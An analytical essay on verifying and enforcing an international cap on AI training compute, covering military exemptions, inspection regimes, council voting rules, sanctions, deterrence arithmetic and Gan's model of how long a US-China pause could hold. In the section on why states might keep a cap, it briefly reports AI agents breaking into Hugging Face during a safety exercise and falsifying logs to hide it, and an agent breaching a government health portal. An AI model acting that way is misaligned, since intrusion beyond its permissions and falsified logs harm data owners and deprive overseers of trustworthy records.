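At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 does about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.4 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so 293 H100s could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

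The chips would fill 37 servers of eight chips each and cost about $9 million at the 2025 price, a fraction of the price of one modern fighter aircraft. The site would draw around 380 kilowatts, so it would fit in an ordinary building on an army base. With 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates, 117 chips would be enough. At 40% utilisation, 30 chips could exceed the lower ceiling for post-training in the same 100 days.

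The US government already has far more than this. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons on more than 44,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for US government customers, adding about 1.3 gigawatts, enough to power roughly a million H100s.

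| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Small exempt facility | 293 | 100 days |
| Venado | about 2,600 | 11 days |
| El Capitan | about 44,000 | 16 hours |
| Amazon's planned government data centres | about 1 million | 42 minutes |

An exemption for government data centres could let the United States keep training at the frontier. In 100 days, a million H100s could do about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the rough range estimated earlier for the largest training runs of 2026. The data centres also have other uses, however, and much of Amazon's new capacity will probably run existing models for civilian agencies.

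The US military also depends heavily on commercial companies. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to the same amount each. If a treaty exempted military work regardless of who does it, as the AI Act does, the government could exempt a training run in a private data centre by ordering it as a defence project.

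Much less is public about China. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, designed the Tianhe supercomputers at the national computing centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou, but China has largely stopped submitting its fastest machines to international rankings. In January 2024 Reuters reported, from public tender documents, that Chinese military institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in small batches. Those purchases are a poor guide to how many chips the military has in total, and a few hundred would be enough to exceed the cap.

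### Why governments want secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from military computers. A codebreaking agency doesn't want rivals to learn how much computing it has or whose codes it is working on. An inspector could plant a listening device or copy a model. Deterrence can also depend on a rival not knowing exactly what a country can do. If China knew how well an American model found flaws in Chinese software, it would know better which systems to protect.

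The draft by Scher and colleagues would give military commanders two more concerns. First, its register of large clusters could serve as a target list in a war. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in fewer places partly so that other countries could disable them if their owner broke the agreement. Second, inspectors might install a switch that turns chips off remotely. The United States and China would both have to agree to use it, but an American commander might fear that Chinese hackers could activate it without American consent.

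Secrecy about location is the weaker part of the governments' case, at least for large sites, which satellites can already find. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their declared strategic arms. They also shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Sharing locations may be riskier for data centres, which can't hide at sea like missile submarines. Still, governments that revealed that much about their nuclear forces could probably reveal how many chips they have.

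What a military model can do is much more sensitive, but an inspector who is checking a training cap doesn't need to know it.

### An exemption that every country may use

A treaty could let every country exclude its military chips from the cap. The rule would be formally equal, but countries with more military chips would benefit more. If the Brazilian army had 300 H100s, it could train one model slightly above the cap in 100 days. El Capitan, the US nuclear weapons supercomputer, could train a model 150 times as large in the same time. A country whose army had no cluster would gain nothing from the exemption.

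The exemption would also attract previously civilian work. A president who wanted to stay ahead of China could move the next large training run to a weapons laboratory. The word "exclusively" wouldn't prevent this, because the government could train a general-purpose model for the army alone and decide a year later to let companies use it. The civilian rules would then apply to the model, but the training run that the cap was meant to prevent would already have happened.

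The United States and China would have their own reasons to worry about such an exemption. Nearly any army can afford 300 chips, so dozens of countries could use the exemption to train models above the cap, and neither Washington nor Beijing could inspect those models.

### No exemption

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains no exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Its limits on training and its requirement to declare clusters cover government machines as well as private ones. The El Capitan supercomputer would be covered even if nobody used it for AI, because the rule applies to chips capable of training AI.

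Under these rules, armed forces could still run existing models, and they could train new ones below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. That should be enough for many specialised tasks, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage.

If the US Air Force wanted to train a model on classified reports in a larger run, say 10²³ FLOP, staff of the treaty's technical body would see the code and data, and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run. Under the draft, inspectors may not remove classified data, and the Air Force could log who looked at it. But Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China, without filtering. Read literally, this would entitle China to whatever the staff had learned from the Air Force's reports. Neither country's military is likely to accept that, so the drafters would need to narrow the article.

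The draft also gives the United States and China something close to an exemption from surprise inspections. Any Party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China both approve. Either can therefore block an inspection of its own bases. Brazil, for example, could not insist on an inspection of the Pentagon, even though the cap would legally cover it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the country under suspicion has no vote.

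The two countries could also create a real exemption later. The draft already allows exceptions for activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. If neither country vetoed an exception for some kind of military AI training, the other countries could not stop it.

### Inspection with sensitive equipment covered

Scher and colleagues would deal with secrecy mainly by changing how inspectors work. At sensitive sites they would rely more on automatic instruments and have less physical access. Arms inspectors have worked under similar restrictions before:

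- Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design.
- Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former missile factories and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile.
- In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let its inspectors check the pipes and the uranium without seeing the whole machines.

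In each case, inspectors could check what the treaty limited without seeing what the owner wanted to hide. This is harder with computing. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive computers and log them off during a challenge inspection, but inspectors verifying a compute cap would be there to check the computers.

Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power going into the building without reading any data. But at a base with 10,000 H100s, they would have to account for about 97% of the computing to rule out a training run that reached the cap in 100 days, because 293 chips, about 3% of the total, would be enough for one. At El Capitan they would have to account for more than 99%. Slow cables between chips would make training impractical with current methods, but a machine that simulates nuclear explosions needs fast cables too.

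Covered inspection would be reasonably fair to other states if the technical body's own staff carried it out. Brazil, for example, would then get similar reports on an American military base and an American company's data centre, though the report on the base would be less certain.

### A declared quota

A treaty could instead let each country keep a fixed number of chips in buildings closed to inspectors. Other governments would know how many chips were exempt, but not what happened inside the buildings. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought most of their chips through traceable channels, so inspectors could use sales records to look for chips beyond the quota.

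However, a safe quota would be tiny. Over a year at 40% utilisation, 80 H100s would fall just short of the cap, and eight would fall just short of the post-training ceiling. An intelligence agency would have little reason to negotiate for eight chips. A quota of 10,000 chips might be useful, but that many could reach the cap in three days.

Inspectors could install slow cables before losing access to the building, but the owner could replace the cables the next day. A quota on exempt chips would therefore limit how far a country could exceed the cap but would not prevent it from doing so. The quota could make sense as a temporary concession while governments developed better ways to inspect military sites, although Brazil would still have to rely on the Pentagon's account of what the exempt chips were doing.

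### Inspection by the rival

The United States and China could also inspect each other's military sites and keep everyone else out. Both would have strong reasons to look hard for violations. Each would have to reveal its secrets to only one foreign government, but that is the government it most wants to hide them from.

Other countries would learn only whether the two were satisfied. That would be useful to Brazil as long as the two remained rivals, but Brazil could not check their conclusion.

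Brazil has experience of a better arrangement. In 1991 it agreed with Argentina, its long-standing rival, that the two would inspect each other's nuclear facilities, as the Arms Control Association notes. Both had run secret nuclear programmes. The IAEA signed an agreement with both countries the same year and also sends its own inspectors. An AI treaty could similarly let American and Chinese inspectors see the most sensitive equipment, while the technical body counted chips and measured power from outside, then reported its own findings to all members.

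Neither version settles who would inspect the armed forces of other countries. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Indian army would need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, although Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their disputed border as recently as 2020. India would be much more likely to admit an inspector from a country that it and China both trusted, but the draft gives India no right to ask for one.

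## Who could enforce a cap against the states that control the chips

Suppose inspectors find evidence that a company has trained a model with ten times the compute the cap allows. If the company is Brazilian, the United States can stop its supply of chips, but if it is American, other governments have to rely on the treaty's decision rules and on whatever pressure they can apply themselves.

### Who decides that a state has cheated

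Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would decide on enforcement. At first, only the United States and China would have seats, each with a veto. Both would have to agree before the council could inspect a suspected site, find that a country had broken the agreement, or respond with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips or a call for sanctions. The United States could therefore block a case against itself at any of these points, while Brazil, without a seat, would have no vote in a case against it.

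Brazil could still complain about the United States. American officials would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer did not satisfy Brazil, it could take the matter to the Executive Council, where the United States would be one of the two judges.

The two members would also appoint the head of the technical body, set its budget and pay for it. They could amend the treaty for everyone without a vote by the other members. Because monitored training runs need approval from both countries' inspectors, China could respond to a suspected American violation by refusing to approve any more American runs, which Brazil could not do because its approval is not required.

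The earlier version from If Anyone Builds It has a 15-member council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten go to countries elected from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a majority can order a challenge inspection. The United States could not by itself block an inspection of its own sites, though it could vote against one and object to particular inspectors.

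Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by barring the accuser as well as the accused from voting, and by giving the council only 12 hours to reach the three-quarters majority needed to stop an inspection.

| Body | What an inspection of an American site needs | What the United States could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Agreement of the United States and China | Block it |
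| Council in the If Anyone Builds It version | 8 votes out of 15 | Vote against it and object to inspectors |
| CWC council | A request, unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | Nothing under the treaty, though American law lets the President refuse |
| UN Security Council | 9 votes out of 15 and no veto | Veto it |

The war in Syria showed how much the voting rule can matter. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, the CWC's inspectorate, into who had used chemical weapons there. In June 2018 the CWC's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible, and Russia, which objected, had no veto. Majority voting can also affect a great power directly, though only mildly so far. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's council.

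### The case for giving both leaders a veto

Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement can work without both the United States and China, so its rules have to reflect their power. A small council can also act quickly. They allow for more members, including countries with particular leverage over AI development, which could describe the Netherlands or South Korea.

Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to keep monitoring each other through their own intelligence agencies, whatever the council decides. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide activities from them. If the United States vetoed an inspection in Texas, China could draw its own conclusions and respond. They point out that no agreement can stop a country from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

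This is a reasonable answer for China, because the American veto would prevent a formal finding but not a Chinese response. It is a poor answer for Brazil. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* version, the agency would have to give every member enough information to judge whether a training run had broken the treaty. Under the later draft, only the United States and China are sure to receive the evidence. If China accused the United States of a violation and the United States denied it, Brazil might have no way to tell which was right.

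A consensus rule is also risky when a decision is urgent. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the CWC's council decides by majority because possible violations need a prompt response, which members could easily block if consensus were required. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks its methods for handling violations worked well until the disputes over Syria and the Salisbury poisoning divided its members. Majority voting lets members act despite such political divisions, though it doesn't remove them.

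Adding members without changing the consensus rule would make the problem worse. If the Netherlands and Japan joined the Executive Council, four countries could block inspections of themselves instead of two.

### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the accused state cannot veto one. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for a challenge inspection.

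Several risks probably discourage governments from requesting inspections. A request must include information that supports the suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intercepted message. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because somebody had moved the evidence, the accused state could claim to have been cleared. It might also retaliate with its own request. The council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the cost.

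Governments also had other options in Syria. On 14 April 2018, a week after a suspected chemical attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, partly because one of the targets was a questionable choice. An inspection might have produced evidence that more countries accepted, but it would not have punished anyone, and the three governments also wanted punishment.

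These costs would also discourage challenge inspections of data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors. During that time, officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles, but they wouldn't see an engineer inside deleting a model.

Routine inspections at short notice would avoid some of these problems. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, and neither had to accuse the other of a violation. The AI draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Some of those would be easier to use if they were converted to routine visits that required no accusation or council vote. Other members would need a share of these visits, or only the United States and China would benefit.

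### What other states could do to a supplier

A vote against the United States would achieve little unless somebody could act on it. The table lists the main options, with rough estimates of how fast they would work.

| Means of pressure | Who could use it against the United States | How fast | Do existing chips blunt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the AI race | China | Training could restart within days | No, China would use its own |
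| Withholding chips and the inputs to make them | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Months, or years for lithography machines | Yes |
| Withholding minerals | China | Weeks as a threat, months for factories | Yes |
| Sanctions | Mainly China and the European Union | Months to years | Mostly |
| Leaving the agreement | Any member | A year's notice | Yes |
| Disabling data centres | China, perhaps Russia | Hours to days | No |

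How quickly other governments must respond depends on the violation. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap in under six hours, before anyone could react. A run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the estimated size of this year's largest, would take a million H100s about 70 days at half speed, so other governments might have weeks to stop this more dangerous violation if they noticed it early.

If China detected American cheating, it could start training larger models itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this possibility can help stabilise an agreement that relies on monitoring, because the injured side can abandon its limits at once. If chips enforced the limits automatically, one side might secretly learn to bypass them while the other side's chips remained limited.

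However, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, so the run that took American developers 70 days would take Chinese developers about 16 months. Resuming the race would also end the agreement for everyone else. Brazil, for example, would lose whatever safety the cap had provided, despite having no part in the violation or the response.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could stop most new AI chips from reaching the United States by jointly withholding the chips and inputs they supply. A halt to deliveries of finished chips and memory would affect new data centres within months. A ban on sales of new lithography machines would take years to have an effect, because installed machines would keep working as long as their owners could get parts and service.

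None of this would disable chips already running in the United States. But chips usually last only a few years, and world capacity has been growing so fast that the effect on the balance of power could be large. Suppose the United States has 72 of the world's 100 units of capacity and gets no more chips, while capacity elsewhere keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. After one year, the rest of the world would have 92 units and the United States would have 72.

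That calculation is too favourable to the embargo, since the rest of the world also depends on American chip designs and design software. Even ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. The four governments also rely on American military protection, Taiwan most of all. They could badly damage the American AI industry, but they seem unlikely to agree to do so over one disputed training run.

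The draft gives them little legal protection. Members must not retaliate against "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and airstrikes, but the draft lists trade restrictions separately, as something to try first. Read literally, it protects a country that bombs an American data centre better than one that stops selling memory chips to it. The drafters presumably didn't intend this and could easily fix it.

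### China's rare-earth controls in 2025

China has already used its control of raw materials against the United States, and the dispute offers some evidence of what such pressure can achieve. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for rare-earth magnets. It announced wider controls on 9 October. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, these would have required even foreign companies in third countries to get Chinese permission to export products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth materials.

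President Trump threatened a 100% import duty on Chinese goods and a ban on sales of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. He met President Xi in South Korea at the end of October. On 7 November China suspended its October rare-earth export controls, some of which had not yet taken effect, for a year.

The United States made concessions too. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that it agreed to delay its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended American export controls to companies half-owned by firms on a government blacklist. It also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3. China agreed to drop an extra 24% tariff on American goods but kept the April licences in force.

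The dispute moved from new controls to a truce in about a month, and the United States postponed an export rule that mattered to China. The deal covered many other subjects, so it is hard to tell how much the minerals contributed. Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips. That is weak evidence that the pressure failed, because China had told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips.

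The pressure was strong partly because replacements were slow to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* cites American government figures showing that China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024. According to the article, none of the new Western production was likely to reach a large scale within a year. China's leverage will weaken as other countries open refineries, but it still has some. When China extended the truce by two months in November 2026, it kept a separate ban on exporting the minerals to American military users, according to an analyst quoted by VOA.

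Using minerals to enforce a training cap would be harder. American developers could finish a 70-day run on chips they already had, so China would have to rely on wider economic damage to change the American government's mind. Washington could threaten new tariffs, as it did in 2025. Other countries would suffer too, since the October controls applied to everyone. Only China has this leverage, so it would help Brazil only when China agreed with Brazil.

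### Sanctions, withdrawal and force

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds few concrete proposals for enforcing cooperation on AI and suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Such sanctions can do a lot of harm without changing a government's policy. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons through years of them. The United States has a far larger economy and the world's main currency, so sanctions by Brazil alone would hardly affect it.

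The European Union could do more by banning companies from selling services based on an illegally trained model. This would reduce the profits from the training without stopping it, and it would have little effect on a government that wanted the model for its army.

If Brazil left the agreement, it would mostly hurt itself, because it would have to give up its large clusters and would then lose access to new chips. General treaty law lets a country suspend a treaty if another member seriously breaches it, without waiting out the year of notice in the draft, but the practical result for Brazil would be much the same. If the United States left, nobody could easily collect its chips.

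Disabling a data centre is the only option that acts directly on existing chips. The draft allows any member to do this as a last resort, by hacking, seizure or military attack, if it has credible evidence of an illegal attempt to develop superintelligence. In practice, Brazil couldn't attack a data centre in Virginia, and China would risk nuclear war if it did.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, the target had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than its attackers. These cases suggest that powerful countries will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that anyone would use it against the United States or China.

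A threat of war might still work against a state that controls the chips. In a hypothetical scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war unless American AI development slows down. The United States accepts inspections aimed mostly at itself. A real American president might instead decide the threat was empty and refuse. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that deterrence would make dangerous AI less likely overall.

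Scher and colleagues mention some less violent alternatives that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that would permanently shut down the chips there. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or developers could place important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner's government broke the agreement. Placing clusters abroad would give some smaller states real power over a supplier. If a large share of American training capacity were in Brazil and Canada, the United States would need their cooperation to use it, and would have strong reasons never to agree to such an arrangement.

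### How likely detection has to be

A weak penalty can still deter cheating if detection is likely enough. Suppose a government would gain *B* from a successful breakout, in which it abandons the cap and gets a decisive lead before others can respond. It gains *C* from an agreement that everyone keeps, and loses *L* if others catch it cheating. Its payoff with no agreement is zero.

If *p* is the chance that others catch the cheat and respond in time, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. A purely calculating government keeps the agreement if this is less than *C*, which gives:

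*p* > (*B* − *C*) / (*B* + *L*)

With a breakout gain of 100, an agreement worth 20 and a penalty of 50, the chance has to be above 80/150, or 53%. If the penalty is only 10, it has to be above 80/110, or 73%.

| Gain from breakout | Value of the agreement | Penalty | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 53% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 73% |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 36% |
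| 50 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why resuming the race is a weak punishment. If China responds to American cheating only by dropping its own limits, both countries are back to having no agreement. The penalty is then zero, and the chance of detection has to be above 80% to deter cheating. If the United States also keeps a head start worth 10 from its illegal run, that chance has to be above 89%.

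Making the agreement more valuable can also deter cheating. When the penalty is 10, raising the agreement's value from 20 to 60 lowers the required chance from 73% to 36%. Raising the penalty by 40 instead lowers it only to 53%. A government that thought a breakout would probably kill its own people would see little or no gain in one and might not need deterring at all.

Detecting a violation is useful only if somebody responds. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave the response open. If other governments acted on only half of the violations they detected, the chance of a response to any violation would be at most 50%, which is too low to deter the government in the first example.

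*The Closing Window* acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to act, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. This is plausible for China but less convincing for the Netherlands, which has no frontier developer to restrain and could have joined mainly to protect its trade.

The formula also helps explain the complaint about unequal enforcement. Suppose Brazil and the United States would gain equally from cheating, but Brazil would face a penalty of 150 from a chip embargo and sanctions, while the United States would face a penalty of 10. A 32% chance of being caught would then be enough to deter Brazil, but deterring the United States would take a 73% chance. The treaty therefore needs better inspections in the United States than in Brazil, but the draft lets the United States veto challenge inspections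 of itself.

The CWC's rule denying the accused a vote would fix part of this, and the United States and China could not easily call it unacceptable in principle, since both already belong to that treaty. Raising the penalty would be harder. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could promise in advance to stop deliveries together to any country that the other members found in violation, until inspectors confirmed that the violation had ended. A joint promise would make it harder for Washington to single out one of them for retaliation, but each would still have to decide whether to keep it.

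## Whether states that host the leading developers would keep the promise

Other countries probably could not punish the United States or China enough to hold them to a cap, so compliance would depend largely on whether the two wanted to keep it. Brazil would have to judge this before it signed, and the United States and China would have to make the same judgment about each other.

### What they would gain by cheating

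A company that trained a model larger than the cap allows could sell something nobody else had. Investors already put an enormous value on the American lead. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model reportedly trained for under $6 million. Nvidia then lost about $589 billion in market value in one day, according to Dodge and Hochberg. An American president who accepted a cap would give investors worse news than R1's release.

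A better model is also useful to spies and armies. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system. A government with such a model could patch its own computers and break into its rival's. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

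The lead could also become more valuable as AI speeds up AI research. Gan models a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that, with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start. In his model, the period lasts 18 months if there is no pause, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. Nobody knows whether real progress would follow this path, but a government that expected it to would value a few months' head start very highly.

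### Why they might keep the cap anyway

The same prospect gives Beijing and Washington a reason to slow down, since an AI system that nobody controlled would threaten both. Two incidents in 2026 made that threat less hypothetical. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents got into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Chinese officials might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or an attack.

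Some developers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have asked for restraint. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence, according to VOA. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", which is vaguer than calling for a joint slowdown. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and demanded a pause.

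These statements are some evidence that the fear is sincere, because a slowdown would cost the companies sales. But a joint slowdown would cost each of them less than stopping alone and would protect the leading companies from newcomers. American executives also can't make promises on behalf of Chinese developers.

### How long a pause could hold in Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two self-interested countries could keep an agreement to pause. His calibration is illustrative: he took some of the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose others himself.

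He begins with a leading country that stops while a follower continues. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower has less left to learn.

Suppose the follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. At that speed it would catch a halted leader in six months. But when it has closed half the gap, diffusion gives it only 0.4 units a month, and near the end it has little besides its own 0.2. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is:

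*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Here *G* is the gap when the leader stops, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With *G* = 6, *a* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.133, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. The leader can therefore pause for about twice the length of its six-month lead.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and chose the amount of diffusion to fit it, so the figure is not a finding. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months.

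Gan then considers an agreement under which both countries stop. In his example, each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it pauses while the other country gets away with cheating

These values assume a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

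Monitoring changes this because a country that detects cheating in time can restart its own programme, leaving the cheat with only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%. The deterrence formula for enforcement gives the same answer if the only penalty is a resumed race. Neither country would spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the agreement can hold only while enough monitoring to deter cheating costs less than that.

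That cost rises over time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors would have to find cheating sooner, which takes more monitoring. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

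Each row of the table after the first makes one change to the example.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
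| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Safety research extends the agreement because it makes a joint pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. Gan's pause ends after 36 months. His calculation stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on a cheat would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted as planned, but the agreement doesn't collapse at that point.

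All these periods are short compared with the pauses treaty drafters want. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause, and Scher and colleagues think theirs could last decades.

### How far to trust the model

Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence for the numbers his dates depend on. At the 32% threshold, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. A government worried about its survival might want a 90% chance of timely detection. At the start of the pause, that would take about six times as much monitoring as the threshold requires, and over three times as much as either country in the example would pay for.

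Greater fear of AI doesn't necessarily make the agreement stronger. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race between the two countries has about an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses that risk in place of his own milder one, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. With a race risk of 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement barely lasts beyond the first day.

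Gan also assumes that a cheater gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. But in his own calibration, the leader would restart after the full 36 months and still be the first to surpass human scientists. Cheating would be as tempting as the model assumes only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack.

The mechanism in Gan's model is more convincing than the dates. In the model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if the follower's computing power stopped growing. The draft by Scher and colleagues could help because it would let the United States and China limit chip production. A cap on training runs alone would let the time to respond keep shrinking each year.

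Even where the agreement can hold, Gan doesn't predict that it will, since a country that expects the other to race still does best by racing too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are not negotiating a cap. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither measure limits what anyone may train. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

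Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had already led a first session that month, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The newspaper reported in November that the next session would take place on the 27th, but it is unclear whether it did.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though he had been reluctant to add any in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has said what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would happen.

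The presidents' understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions also lacks detail. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or be monitored.

The rest of American policy points towards more competition. At the Shenzhen summit Trump called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The White House accord with six technology companies is voluntary and doesn't cap their training.

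Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he means it, the United States couldn't back up its promise by placing important clusters in third countries.

China's public position is friendlier to joint rules. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described three goals for the November talks in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*:

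- a shared definition of a major AI risk
- incident reports with deadlines and consequences for failing to report
- a wider discussion in which more countries have a say

The third goal might appeal to Brazil. But none of the three would limit Chinese training, so China has not offered to bind itself as a symmetric cap requires.

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks September's results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. A president who expects to win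 also has more to lose from a cap.

### The case that AI does not suit arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think negotiators should not even try. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose ability that depends on chips, factories, talent and electricity. In their view, nobody can inspect or cap computing time, models or engineering talent.

They also think the political problem would remain even if the technical one were solved. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that adversaries with deeply different goals cannot agree on limits that matter. They say that China is behind, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it cheated. They would deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access for as long as possible, and they cite estimates that the West's advantage at the chokepoints could last five to ten years.

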